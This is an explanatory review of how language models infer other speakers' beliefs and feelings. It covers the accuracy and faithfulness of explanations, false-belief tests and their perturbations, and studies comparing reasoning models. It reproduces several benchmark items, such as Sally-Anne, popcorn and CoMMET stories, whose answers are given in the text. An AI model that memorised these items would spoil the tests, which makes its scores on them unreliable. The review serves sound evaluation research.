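# Perspective-taking and explanation in AI dialogue: can a model's account of another speaker's intent and emotion be checked?

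## What it means to infer another speaker's mind, and what there is to check

People work out what others believe, want and feel from what they say and do. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Researchers have recently tried to get something like it from dialogue systems, the programs that hold conversations, often by having the system write down what the other speaker thinks or feels before it answers. The resulting text is a perspective explanation, in which a model states another speaker's beliefs, wants or feelings and gives its grounds. A short office exchange shows what such an explanation can get right or wrong.

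Joel and Hanna have each drafted a plan for the same product launch. Joel writes to Hanna that the team will use his plan. She answers, "Fine, do it your way." Joel asks a language model to help him write back.

Hanna may have read both plans and agree that his will do, in which case a good reply thanks her and moves on to the next step. She may resent the decision. Breezy thanks would then make things worse, and Joel would do better to acknowledge her work and ask what she would keep from it. Or she may be in a hurry, typing five words on her way into a meeting with no strong feelings about the launch. She would then want one line now and the details later, and an apology would puzzle her. Her words fit all three readings, so Joel needs other information to choose between them, such as how hard she argued for her plan, how she usually writes and what was in her calendar that morning.

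### Beliefs, feelings, and beliefs about beliefs

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff's (1978) study of chimpanzees, *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* They said that a creature has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself or others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because whoever attributes them can use them to predict behaviour. Joel, for example, cannot see whether Hanna is resentful, but if he infers that she is, he will expect her to be slow to volunteer for his launch.

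Usage has drifted since. Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, asked a panel of specialists to agree on a vocabulary. The panel recommended "mentalizing" for the general ability and keeping "theory of mind" for one way of exercising it, using everyday psychological knowledge. Most work on language models still uses "theory of mind" for the general ability. Perspective-taking is narrower and means considering a situation from another person's position, with only what that person knows, wants and feels. Empathy, as the panel defined it, involves experiencing the other person's feeling. Joel can attribute resentment to Hanna without feeling any himself. Likewise, one can check a language model's account of Hanna without answering whether the model has experiences of its own.

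Attributions also come in orders. "Hanna thinks the decision is final" is first-order. "Hanna thinks that Joel does not care how she feels" is second-order, because it places one person's mental state inside another's. The second order matters in ordinary talk because a speaker with the same feeling can use the same words to make the listener think different things. Suppose Hanna does resent the decision. If she wrote "Fine" sarcastically, she wants Joel to notice her resentment. If she wrote it to hide her annoyance, she wants him to believe her and may not welcome a reply that mentions it.

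Inferring what someone feels takes more information than inferring what they believe. What Hanna has seen and heard limits what she can believe. If nobody told her that a budget cut led the team to drop her plan, she does not know about the cut. Her feelings also depend on what she wanted, so believing that the team dropped her plan could leave her bitter or relieved.

There is some evidence that people use partly separate abilities to infer beliefs and feelings. Jarvis, Keage and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, showed 114 older adults short films of sincere, sarcastic and lying exchanges and asked what the characters were thinking, doing and feeling. If a single ability produced all the answers, responses to any two types of question should rise and fall together across the different kinds of scene, but they did not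 for any pair of the three types. However, when Jarvis and colleagues applied the same analysis to two well-known earlier studies, the apparent split between beliefs and feelings disappeared. Even so, a system's good scores on beliefs are not enough reason to assume that it will read feelings well.

### Two accounts of how people do it

According to a view called theory-theory, people carry a rough theory of how minds cause behaviour and apply it case by case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes a version in which beliefs and desires, like atoms or gravity in physics, are hidden causes known through the laws that connect them. One such law is that someone who wants an outcome, and believes that a certain action will bring it about, will decide to take that action, other things being equal. Joel would need a few more laws, such as that people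 who put weeks into something tend to resent it when others set it aside without discussion. He knows that Hanna spent weeks on her plan and that nobody discussed it, so he concludes that she probably resents this. Most of this knowledge is tacit, and theory-theorists disagree about where it comes from. Some think that each child works it out from evidence, much as a scientist would, while others think it comes from a specialised mental module, which may be inborn.

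Simulation theorists think that people can mostly do without such laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who guesses her opponent's next move by imagining herself on the other side of the board. She feeds the opponent's likely beliefs and goals into her own decision-making and attributes the result to the opponent, so she needs no store of facts about how people think. Joel would likewise imagine having written the plan that lost, and notice what he would mean by "Fine". The characteristic error of this method is to attribute one's own traits to the other person. If Joel gets over setbacks within the hour and fails to set that trait aside, he will read Hanna's message as agreement, because that is what he would have meant. People often make such egocentric errors, and simulation theorists count them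 as evidence for their theory.

Many researchers now accept some mixture of the two. The dispute carries over to language models because *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2024) bases a method on simulation theory. The model first picks out the events a character knows about, then answers questions from those alone. It is unclear how much this resembles human simulation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that imagining oneself to be a suspension bridge takes a theory of bridges, and that imagining oneself to be another person should be no different. Simulation theorists replied that people can simulate one another without a theory because they are alike. It is not obvious that this reply applies to language models. A model might list exactly what Hanna knows, then answer from general knowledge about slighted colleagues, which is closer to what theory-theorists describe.

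### What a language model does with a message

A large language model is a program that predicts text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that the program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness"). It then computes how probable each possible next token is. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the predictions fit an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. A model can respond to a possibly resentful remark such as "Fine, do it your way" without anyone entering a rule about resentment, largely because its training text includes people writing such things and other people reacting.

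A prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies. Joel's prompt might contain the two messages, some background on Hanna and a request for a draft. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. Developers use it to make models follow instructions, favour answers that human raters prefer, and reason at length before they respond. Training on raters' preferences could matter here, since raters may like a sympathetic tone whether or not anyone is upset.

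In a chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before its answer. A prompt can ask for this, as in one that Wilf and colleagues used, which ends with "Reason step by step before answering." The model computes each new token from the text so far, so a written remark that Hanna is resentful becomes part of the input to the reply and may or may not change it. Prefilling constrains the model more strongly, because the developer fixes the first words of the output and the model has to continue from them. Starting the output with "From Hanna's point of view" pushes the model towards her side of the exchange. If the first words are "Hanna is angry because", the model will probably go on to list reasons for anger even if she is perfectly content.

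### Four checks on an explanation

Suppose the model writes, "Hanna resents the decision, because she spent weeks on her plan and nobody discussed it." A reader deciding whether to rely on this sentence can ask four questions.

1. Is it true of Hanna? This is the accuracy of the explanation.
2. Did it drive the reply that the model drafted? This is its faithfulness.
3. When the model predicts what Hanna will do, do the predictions fit the explanation?
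4. Does the reading survive a change of wording or setting, and does it change when the facts about Hanna change?

Suppose that Hanna does resent the decision, and that the model's draft is a careful apology. If the model apologises to everyone, it would write the same apology even if its sentence about resentment were replaced with one about Hanna being in a hurry. The explanation was accurate about Hanna but had no effect on the draft. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a paper on systems that combine images and text, notes that an explanation can be objectively correct and still be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes how the system reached its answer. People notice plausibility instead, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how convincing an explanation is to its readers. They point out that an explanation can be plausible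 without being faithful. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that different proxies may capture different aspects of it.

Now suppose that Hanna was running for a train when she wrote her message. The model writes that she is resentful, and this time the apology depends on that sentence and would disappear if the sentence were changed. The explanation is faithful to how the model produced the apology but wrong about Hanna. She is the best source on how she felt, though she may be too polite to say or may misremember. If three colleagues read her message and agree that she sounds cross, that is good evidence of how the message sounds but weaker evidence of how she felt.

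The third check is whether the explanation is consistent with the model's later predictions. After writing that Hanna is resentful, the model might tell Joel that she will gladly give up her weekend for his launch. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) distinguishes explicit theory of mind, naming a mental state correctly, from applied theory of mind, using it to predict or judge behaviour. On one test, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, named the right mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour 28.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. Consistency does not show that an explanation is faithful, because one composed after the reply cannot have caused it, yet may fit every prediction the model goes on to make.

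A stable reading should change little if the names are different or the message is sent by chat instead of email, but evidence that Hanna herself had asked the team to drop her plan should overturn it. Researchers call a small change like this, which alters the correct answer or removes a familiar cue, a perturbation. If the model still writes that Hanna is resentful after this change, it was probably relying on the phrase, which often does signal resentment, and was partly lucky to read the original message correctly. An explanation can also be stable and consistent without being true. A model that interprets every curt message as sulking will give the same reading whatever the names are and make predictions that match it, but it will be wrong about people who are just busy.

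### Giving "real inference" a meaning

People have long argued about whether models really infer mental states or only match familiar patterns, and the two sides often mean different things. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, separate two questions. A person sees someone's action A and attributes a mental state M to them through a mental procedure f. A model receives the same A and produces M′ through a procedure f′. The first question is whether M′ = M, meaning the model gives the answers people give. The second is whether f′ = f, meaning it reaches them in the same way. M′ can equal M even when f′ differs from f, just as a lookup table can return 56 for 7 × 8 without multiplying. In a false-belief task, the right answer depends on a belief that the reader knows to be false. For example, Anne doesn't know that someone has moved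 her fork from the kitchen to the bedroom. A model may correctly answer that she will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually there.

Hu and colleagues find that most of the evidence for theory of mind in language models concerns matching answers, while most of the evidence against it concerns the procedure. Both sets of evidence can be sound. Keller and Eisenmann rightly reject the argument that learning by next-token prediction settles the matter, because a training objective specifies what training rewards and leaves open what procedure will emerge. Testing whether f′ = f is also difficult because theory-theorists and simulation theorists disagree about what f is in people, which leaves no settled human procedure to compare with a model's.

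Researchers can look for situations where rival explanations of a success predict different behaviour, and test there. Premack and Woodruff already did this with Sarah, a chimpanzee who watched videos of a man trying to reach bananas and picked the photograph that showed the solution in 21 of 24 trials. She could have matched objects in the photograph to objects in the video, so they included all the objects in every scene. If she had been choosing what she would do herself, the actor's identity should have made no difference, but she chose the good outcome in all eight trials for a trainer she liked and in only two of eight for a man she did not care for. Follow-up trials showed that she also preferred some photographs to others, so even this result needed further controls.

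The same approach can define "infer" and "match patterns" in Hanna's case. A model infers to the extent that its reading changes with evidence about what she knows and wants, stays the same when only incidental details change, and carries over into its predictions about her. It matches patterns to the extent that its reading depends on the phrase itself. On this definition, both models and people can do some of each. Premack and Woodruff granted that people's expectations in very familiar situations rest on association.

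*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses another operational definition, based on choices in games. In the inspection game, an employee works or shirks while an employer decides whether to inspect. People and models repeatedly played the employee against an algorithm. The researchers compared how well three formulas predicted each player's choices: one that learns only from past payoffs, one that also tracks the employer's habits, and one that anticipates how the player's own moves will shift the employer's expectations. The last, which amounts to second-order reasoning, fitted the human players best. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, OpenAI's GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the sophistication of its opponent and outperformed the human players. A good fit shows that the choices look as though the player had computed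 them that way, but this is still evidence from the outside. A game with two or three possible moves is also much simpler than an email about a product launch.

The experiment also gives a reason not to treat better results as evidence for the explanations that come with them. In one condition, the models had to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. With this step, the average payoff of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 14.2 to 22.4 points per round, even though its stated predictions were less accurate than coin tosses.

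## The tasks that test mental-state inference, and what happens when they are altered

Most tests of theory of mind are simpler than a repeated game. A person or a model reads a short story and answers a question about one of its characters. The best known are false-belief tasks like the one about Anne's fork. Psychologists devised these tasks for children, and researchers later gave them to language models, with results that people still dispute.

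### A ball, a bag and an ice cream truck

The Sally-Anne test is about where something is. *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (van Dijk, 2025) describes a version in which Sally has a box and Anne has a basket, both on the table in front of them.

| What happens | Where the ball is | Where Sally thinks it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sally puts the ball in her box | Box | Box |
| Sally leaves | Box | Box |
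| Anne moves the ball to her basket | Basket | Box |
| Sally comes back | Basket | Box |

The question is where Sally will look for the ball. The correct answer is the box, because she still believes the ball is there, though her belief became false while she was out of the room. The test includes a follow-up question about why she will look there, because someone guessing between the two places would be right half the time.

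In a contents task, a character can form a false belief about what a container holds without anything being moved. Hu and colleagues give the example of a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". The reader learns at the start that the bag holds popcorn and no chocolate, before Sam finds it. Sam has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside, so until she reads the label she has no reason to expect one food over the other. After reading it, she believes that the bag holds chocolate, and she will go on believing this until she opens the bag.

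In the second-order version of the Sally-Anne test, an ice cream truck stands by a fountain. Anne runs home for her wallet, expecting the truck to stay where it is. The ice cream man then decides to move to the swings and tells Sally, who assumes that Anne does not know. On his way he meets Anne and tells her too, but Sally does not see this. When Anne's mother tells Sally that Anne has gone to buy ice cream, Sally thinks that Anne has gone to the fountain. By then both girls know where the truck is, but Sally is wrong about what Anne believes.

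### What a valid test has to rule out

Quesque and Rossetti (2020) reviewed the classic tests in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* and found that most do not require representing another person's mental state, and some do not require representing any mental state at all. They set two criteria for a valid test, which de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) use in discussing language models in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*.

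The first criterion, "non-merging", requires the other person's mental state to differ from the test-taker's own. Sally's story meets it because anyone who answers from their own knowledge will wrongly say "basket". If Sally had watched Anne move the ball, "basket" would be correct, and a test-taker could give that answer without thinking about Sally.

The second criterion, "mentalizing", is that no simpler process can produce the right answer. Sally's story does worse on this criterion, because the rule "name the place where the character last put the object" gives "box" every time, and someone could follow it without knowing what a belief is. The popcorn story has a similar shortcut, which is to repeat the label.

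Questions about feelings often don't meet the first criterion. A test-taker who is asked how a man feels after losing his job can report how they would feel and will usually be right. The question tests whether they can infer someone else's feelings only when that person's reaction is unusual, for example because he had been hoping for an excuse to leave.

### Broader tests and their answer keys

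The Sally-Anne story probably appears many times in a model's training text, so newer tests use many more stories and cover more kinds of mental state. ToMBench, FANToM and ToMATO came out between 2023 and 2025, followed by *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) and *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). All five mainly test whether a model can identify mental states, whereas SimpleToM and DialToM test whether it can then use what it has identified.

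| Test | What the model reads | Where the answer key comes from | How scoring works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToMBench | Short stories in Chinese and English, with eight kinds of task | The makers of the test | Multiple choice |
| FANToM | Conversations in which some characters miss information | Which characters had access to what | Every question of a given type about a conversation has to be right |
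| ToMATO | A conversation between two models playing roles | Private thoughts that the models wrote for their characters | Multiple choice |
| CogToM | Short scenes in Chinese and English, with 46 kinds of task | Human annotators, with an expert settling problem cases | Multiple choice, averaged over five orderings of the options |
| CoMMET | Illustrated stories told in instalments | A model's drafts, which three people checked | A model judge marks open answers, and every answer about a story has to be right |

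The source of the answer key affects what a score means. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a ToMATO conversation in which Liam says he can see that something is bothering his friend Ethan and asks what is really going on. The question is how Liam feels when he says this. The options are that he is frustrated because Ethan is not being open, anxious about raising Ethan's money troubles, relieved that Ethan has accepted help, or amused by Ethan's joke. Each option fits some stage of the conversation, but Ethan has not yet mentioned money, accepted help or made the joke, so a reader who follows the order of events should choose frustration.

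This kind of answer key lets a test compare an answer with the speaker's own account of his state, whereas most tests rely on what outsiders think he must have felt. But the speaker is a model playing Liam, and his "thought" is text the model produced on request. A high score therefore shows that one model can recover what another wrote for a character. Real people's feelings are less likely to match their words so neatly. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 82% on ToMATO, the highest of the nine models that Gong and colleagues tested.

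Their highest average score on ToMBench was also 82%, by OpenAI's o3. o3 answered 92% of the questions about beliefs correctly, but 69% of those about desires and 62% of those about knowledge. The score on desires is the most relevant to whether a model can tell what Hanna wanted from the product launch.

FANToM scores look much worse, partly because a model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every question about it correctly. A model that answers each question correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten questions about a conversation right only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of ten). Strict scoring is useful because it catches models that say Anne knows a fact in one answer and imply that she does not in the next. Among the results that de Haan and colleagues collect from an earlier study, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered every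 question correctly for 44% of the conversations. GPT-4o did so for 11%, and several models scored zero.

#### CogToM

CogToM has the widest coverage, with 8,513 questions and tasks on emotion, desire, intention, perception, knowledge, belief and non-literal speech. Tong and colleagues adapted most of the 46 tasks from psychology, then had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 write more items for 44 of them. Pairs of graduate students independently answered the items and marked bad ones, and an expert revised or threw out items where their answers differed from GPT-5.1's. On a task about persuasion, the two students gave the same answer to every question but agreed with GPT-5.1 on only 83%, and the expert found the other 17% defective.

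GPT-5.1 was also one of the 22 models tested. It may have had an advantage on items it had drafted, particularly since disagreement with it was a reason for removing an item. GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max both scored above 80%, while models from 2023 such as Llama 2 scored between 45% and 55%. The test has no human score for comparison. It has a rate of agreement between annotators, which shows how clear the questions are to people but doesn't measure how well people would do on the test.

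Models did poorly on some easy questions. Their median accuracy on perception tasks, such as working out what someone sees from another position, was about 20%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the models must often have preferred a particular wrong answer. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a task about hidden emotions, which children master late, but only 62% on one they master early, judging whether someone knows about a thing from whether they have perceived it. Tong and colleagues suggest that models reach a "simulated" theory of mind through language patterns, without the grounding in perception that children have.

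Tong and colleagues' explanation could be right, but the prompt also asked for only the letter of the answer and forbade reasoning, while people usually need a moment to imagine a scene from the other side of a table. CoMMET includes perception stories that need no picture and let models answer in their own words. On these, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 100% without pictures and 95% with them. The tasks and models differ, so this result does not refute Tong and colleagues, but it makes a general inability to take other people's viewpoints less likely.

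#### CoMMET

Chen and colleagues tested some newer models and collected people's answers to part of the test. They split the stories into those a reader can solve from the text alone and those that need the picture.

| | Text is enough, no pictures shown | Text is enough, pictures shown | Picture needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 76% | 81% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 93% | 92% | 63% |
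| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 87% | 88% | 54% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 79% | 82% | 48% |

The best models now beat ordinary readers at giving careful answers about short written stories, but this doesn't establish that Claude Opus 4.7 understands people better than people do. A single mistake anywhere in a story means failing the whole story, and participants had to write out full answers. Chen and colleagues say that adults sometimes overthought the stories or missed details.

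One type of story remains hard for both people and models. Leo tells his mother that he wants a red race car, then changes his mind and shouts that he wants a blue robot, but she doesn't hear him over the noise in the shop. The race cars are sold out, so she buys a robot and tells him that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. Leo is sad, then opens the bag and is surprised to find the robot. The correct explanation is that he thought his mother had heard him, so he took "the toy you asked for" to mean the robot. The most common wrong answer from models was that Leo thought his mother did not know he had changed his mind. This gets his belief backwards, because if he had thought that, he would have taken her to mean the car. People scored 25% on stories of this kind, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57% without pictures and 29% with them.

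Another of their examples shows a model making up a reason. Marie asks her father for the big cookie. There are three cookies, but from where he stands he can see only the small one and the medium one. Most models, including GPT-5.4, predicted that he would pack the largest. When Chen and colleagues then told them that he packed the medium one and asked why, models replied that the big cookie might be too large for a snack. This explanation is plausible but wrong, because the father believes he is packing the big one. Someone who read it without seeing the picture would have little reason to doubt it.

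### Changing the story

Suppose that Sam's popcorn bag is made of clear plastic and nearly every other word of the story stays the same. Sam can now see the popcorn, so she believes that the bag holds popcorn despite its label. A model that works out what Sam can see will change its answer, but one that has learned that characters in these stories believe labels will still answer "chocolate". This change is a perturbation, and it applies the second of Quesque and Rossetti's criteria because the shortcut that gave the right answer before now gives a wrong one.

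Changes like this were central to an early dispute. In a paper first published in 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave 11 language models a set of location and contents tasks. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. He concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in the models by itself, or the classic tasks do not measure it in people.

Tomer Ullman, who also co-wrote Hu and colleagues' review, replied within weeks with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. Models that had solved the original popcorn story still answered "chocolate" when the bag was transparent. In other alterations, the character could not read the label, or a trusted friend told her what was really inside. Natalie Shapira and colleagues followed with stress tests on a wider range of tasks in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, and again found that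 models failed on the altered versions. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture. They argued that shallow shortcuts could explain much of the models' success.

Hu and colleagues reject the choice that Kosinski offered, using an analogy with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection and touches its own head. An engineer could build a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would not show that it recognises itself or that the test is worthless for animals. In the same way, a task can be good evidence of mental-state inference in children but poor evidence of it in a system that might pass by some other means.

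Failures on the altered tasks also need careful interpretation. When James Strachan and colleagues (2024) tried these alterations on people, the people did worse too, though the models' performance dropped further. An altered story usually requires something extra, such as knowing what transparent plastic lets a person see, and a model that lacks this knowledge may fail even if it can reason about beliefs.

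A story's wording can also affect what readers infer about a character's beliefs. Hu and colleagues quote a story from Shapira and colleagues' dataset about a hard drive that holds audio files but has a label saying "video files", which the story introduces with "Yet, confusingly". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, and then she reads it. Nobody in a real office would draw her attention to the label in this way, but readers expect each sentence in a story to matter, so mentioning the label again can suggest that she believes it.

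Success on altered stories can also become less informative over time, because later models may train on the alterations once they are published. Hu and colleagues point out that such models can score higher by memorizing answers, without otherwise working any differently. They recommend testing openly available models, which do not change between tests.

Another approach is to rewrite the story without changing the answer. In a 2023 study that forms a chapter of van Dijk's thesis, Max van Duijn and colleagues tested models on each original story, a version with new names and objects, and a new story with the same kind of false belief or irony. A model that had only memorised the original should score lower as the stories differ more from it. They also gave the tasks to 73 children aged seven to ten as a human baseline. GPT-family models fine-tuned to follow instructions did better than the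 other models and often better than the children. Models without such fine-tuning mostly failed.

Rewriting a story without changing its facts tests whether a model's correct reading is stable, while altering the facts tests whether the reading responds to them. Neither test shows how the model reached its answer, but Nickel and colleagues have built a dataset of altered stories, with each belief step annotated, that helps in examining this.

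### Does more reasoning help?

A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, typically with rewards for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics. Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether this training helps with nested beliefs.

#### The case that it makes models more robust

de Haan and colleagues gave the Sally-Anne tests and several other story tasks to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and Anthropic's Claude. They ran Claude twice, with its reasoning on and off. They marked answers by hand, giving two points for a correct answer with correct reasoning and one point if the model came close or corrected itself when asked why. On the standard tasks nearly everything was right. The only failure on the Sally-Anne tests came from Grok-3-mini, which mixed up what two characters knew.

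They then wrote new stories around Ullman's alterations, so that the models could not have seen them in training. In one, Jake puts children's toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes a label himself, then reads "nike shoes". With reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, because the label would override his memory. When asked why, it changed its answer, saying that he had just put the toys in himself. It got half credit. With reasoning on, Claude answered correctly the first time.

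Across the 14 altered questions for which de Haan and colleagues report results, Claude scored 10 in total with reasoning and 7 without. The other three models scored between 9 and 9.5. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning training helps models more reliably find solutions they could already find, and does not give them a new kind of theory of mind. As evidence, they note that Claude sometimes began by listing what each character knew without being asked.

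Three points out of 14 is weak evidence, and each alteration had only one story. Turning on Claude's reasoning made little difference on stories about lies, jokes and sarcasm. Claude did slightly worse on sarcasm and slightly better on a double bluff.

Nearly every model failed on two of the alterations. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Adu comes back into the room, and the model must say where he will look for the flower. The intended answer is the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view on top of it. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. This looks very much like pattern matching. De Haan and colleagues offer another explanation, that people picture the room and see the difference at once, while a model has to derive it from the words.

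The story is partly to blame, because it states that Adu does not know what happened while he was away and never mentions him looking around. A careful reader could reasonably think the question is about the moment he walks in, when he still expects the flower to be on the chest. Because each alteration has only one story, one debatable item can decide whether a model seems to understand visibility.

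#### The case that it does not help, or hurts

Gong and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning ones on ToMBench, ToMATO and HiToM. HiToM tests how well models track beliefs about other people's beliefs. In one of its stories, five people leave a bathroom one after another, and some of them move a green pepper between containers. The hardest questions are fourth-order: they ask where one person thinks another thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks the pepper is. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the non-reasoning model's score listed before the reasoning model's.

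| Comparison | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 60.7, 54.7 | 82.2, 79.2 | 79.7, 80.3 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7, 74.7 | 82.2, 81.7 | 79.7, 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4, 54.9 | 78.2, 74.9 | 76.3, 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 55.8, 48.1 | 70.5, 64.8 | 67.4, 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 58.6, 68.0 | 73.2, 71.4 | 75.4, 77.5 |

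Reasoning models scored higher than non-reasoning models in every comparison on ToMBench, but lower in every comparison on ToMATO, in one case by half a point. On HiToM, they scored lower in three of five comparisons. The biggest gap was on fourth-order questions, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 61% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 20%.

Gong and colleagues found that wrong answers on HiToM tended to be long. Hard questions could explain both the length and the errors, so they also varied how much the models reasoned about the same questions. When they raised o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, its HiToM score fell from 84% to 69%. On the other two tests, the setting made almost no difference. When they cut off a small model's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, the score of that model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 48% to 71%.

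In this part of the study, Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, which may be a flaw. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so the cap comes at a little over 8,000 characters, and DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM clustered between 8,000 and 10,000. Some of those answers may have been wrong because the model reached the limit before it could give one. This would also help explain why stopping Qwen3-8B early and making it answer helped so much. The cap may not have had this effect, but until someone repeats the experiment with a higher limit, the claim that long thinking damages the inference itself is weaker than it appears.

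Gong and colleagues' other main finding is that reasoning models often went through the answer options, of which HiToM questions can have as many as 15, looking for ways to justify each one. When the researchers removed the options, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 55% to 69% and Qwen3-8B's rose from 48% to 63% with reasoning, but fell from 56% to 51% without it. Hiding the options until the model had finished thinking helped on HiToM, where the answer is always a container in the story, but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, where a model could reach a good answer that was not on the list.

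#### How far they conflict

Most of the apparent conflict comes from the two studies measuring different things. De Haan and colleagues tested whether models can handle familiar stories when the facts are changed, while Gong and colleagues mostly measured accuracy on the standard versions of three large tests. DeepSeek-R1, the only model in both studies, had no trouble with second-order Sally-Anne stories in the first but got only about half of the second-order HiToM questions right in the second.

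The scoring also differs. de Haan and colleagues used some questions with up to five levels of nested mental states, and DeepSeek-R1 answered the ones at the two deepest levels correctly. But these were true-or-false questions, so a guess would be right half the time, compared with one time in 15 on a multiple-choice question with 15 options. With hand marking, a model could also get half credit for getting close or for correcting itself, while on a multiple-choice test it would get none.

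The two papers agree more about what reasoning training adds than their titles suggest. Both argue that the models often have the ability they need but don't apply it reliably. Gong and colleagues also found that a moderate amount of reasoning helps. When asked to think step by step, DeepSeek-V3 scored 72% on HiToM, up from 67% in the same experiment and 69% in their main one. At its lowest effort setting, o3 scored 84%, well above every non-reasoning model they tested. Their results are evidence against long reasoning on deeply nested questions, but much weaker evidence against reasoning models in general.

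They do disagree about whether reasoning makes models robust to changes in the prompt. Removing the answer options moved DeepSeek-R1's score by 14 points, which suggests that reasoning doesn't make models robust to every change. Qwen3-8B's score moved by 15 points with reasoning on and by only 5 with it off. Reasoning may help a model notice that a box is see-through but still leave it easily distracted by a list of containers.

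Some of the older results that de Haan and colleagues cite in support of reasoning models also complicate their case. One test, a reworded set of Sally-Anne stories, includes control items in which the character's belief about the object is true. As OpenAI's o3-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 63% to nearly 100%, while its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 66% to 29%, leaving its average at 64%. It seems to have treated characters as mistaken more often, whether they were or not. The larger o1 improved on true beliefs with more effort, from 37% to 49%. But at the higher setting it got 97% of the false-belief questions right, so a test with only false beliefs would have made it look almost perfect.

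## Prompts that make a model take another person's perspective

Changing the prompt is a cheaper alternative to reasoning training. Since 2023, researchers have tried several prompts that tell a model to take another person's perspective. A short story is enough to show how they work.

1. Hanna and Joel are in the office. The phone for the product demo is in the drawer.
2. Joel tells Hanna that she is giving the demo at three.
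3. "Great," says Hanna, and she goes to lunch.
4. Joel moves the phone to the cupboard.

Hanna will look for the phone in the drawer because she missed the move. How she feels about giving the demo depends on how she meant "Great", not on anything she missed. A prompt that helps a model answer the first question may not help with the second.

### Hiding what the person missed

SimToM, which Wilf and colleagues based on simulation theory, uses two separate prompts. The first contains the story and the question "Which events does Hanna know about?" The model should write out events 1 to 3. The second contains only that list and the question of where she will look. Since the list does not include the move, the model should answer "the drawer".

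Wilf and colleagues tested this on false-belief questions from two datasets. ToMi has Sally-Anne stories generated from templates, and BigToM has more natural stories that GPT-4 wrote. They also ran ablations, removing or replacing one part of the method to see how much the results depend on it. These are the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, choosing between two answers.

| Procedure | ToMi | BigToM |
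| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer directly | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| Reason step by step, then answer | 34.0% | 56.3% |
| SimToM | 81.0% | 70.5% |
| SimToM's two steps in a single prompt | 58.8% | 50.8% |
| Two prompts, with general reasoning as the first step | 31.8% | 37.3% |
| SimToM with three worked examples of filtering | 85.5% | 90.5% |
| Answer from a list that people had filtered | 96.0% | 96.0% |

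Using two prompts is not enough by itself, because the version with general reasoning in the first step did worse than answering directly. The most informative row is the last, where people had decided what the character knew and the model got nearly everything right. This suggests that its main difficulty was making that decision. But the second step hardly tests theory of mind, since nearly all of the mental-state inference happens in the filtering. Given events 1 to 3, a model can find the drawer by looking for the last place the story mentions.

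The gains from SimToM were uneven across models. GPT-4's score on ToMi rose from 25.5% to 87.8% with SimToM, though step-by-step reasoning alone brought it to 74.3%. On BigToM, GPT-4 did slightly worse with SimToM than with step-by-step reasoning. One of the two Llama 2 models lost about four points on ToMi when using SimToM.

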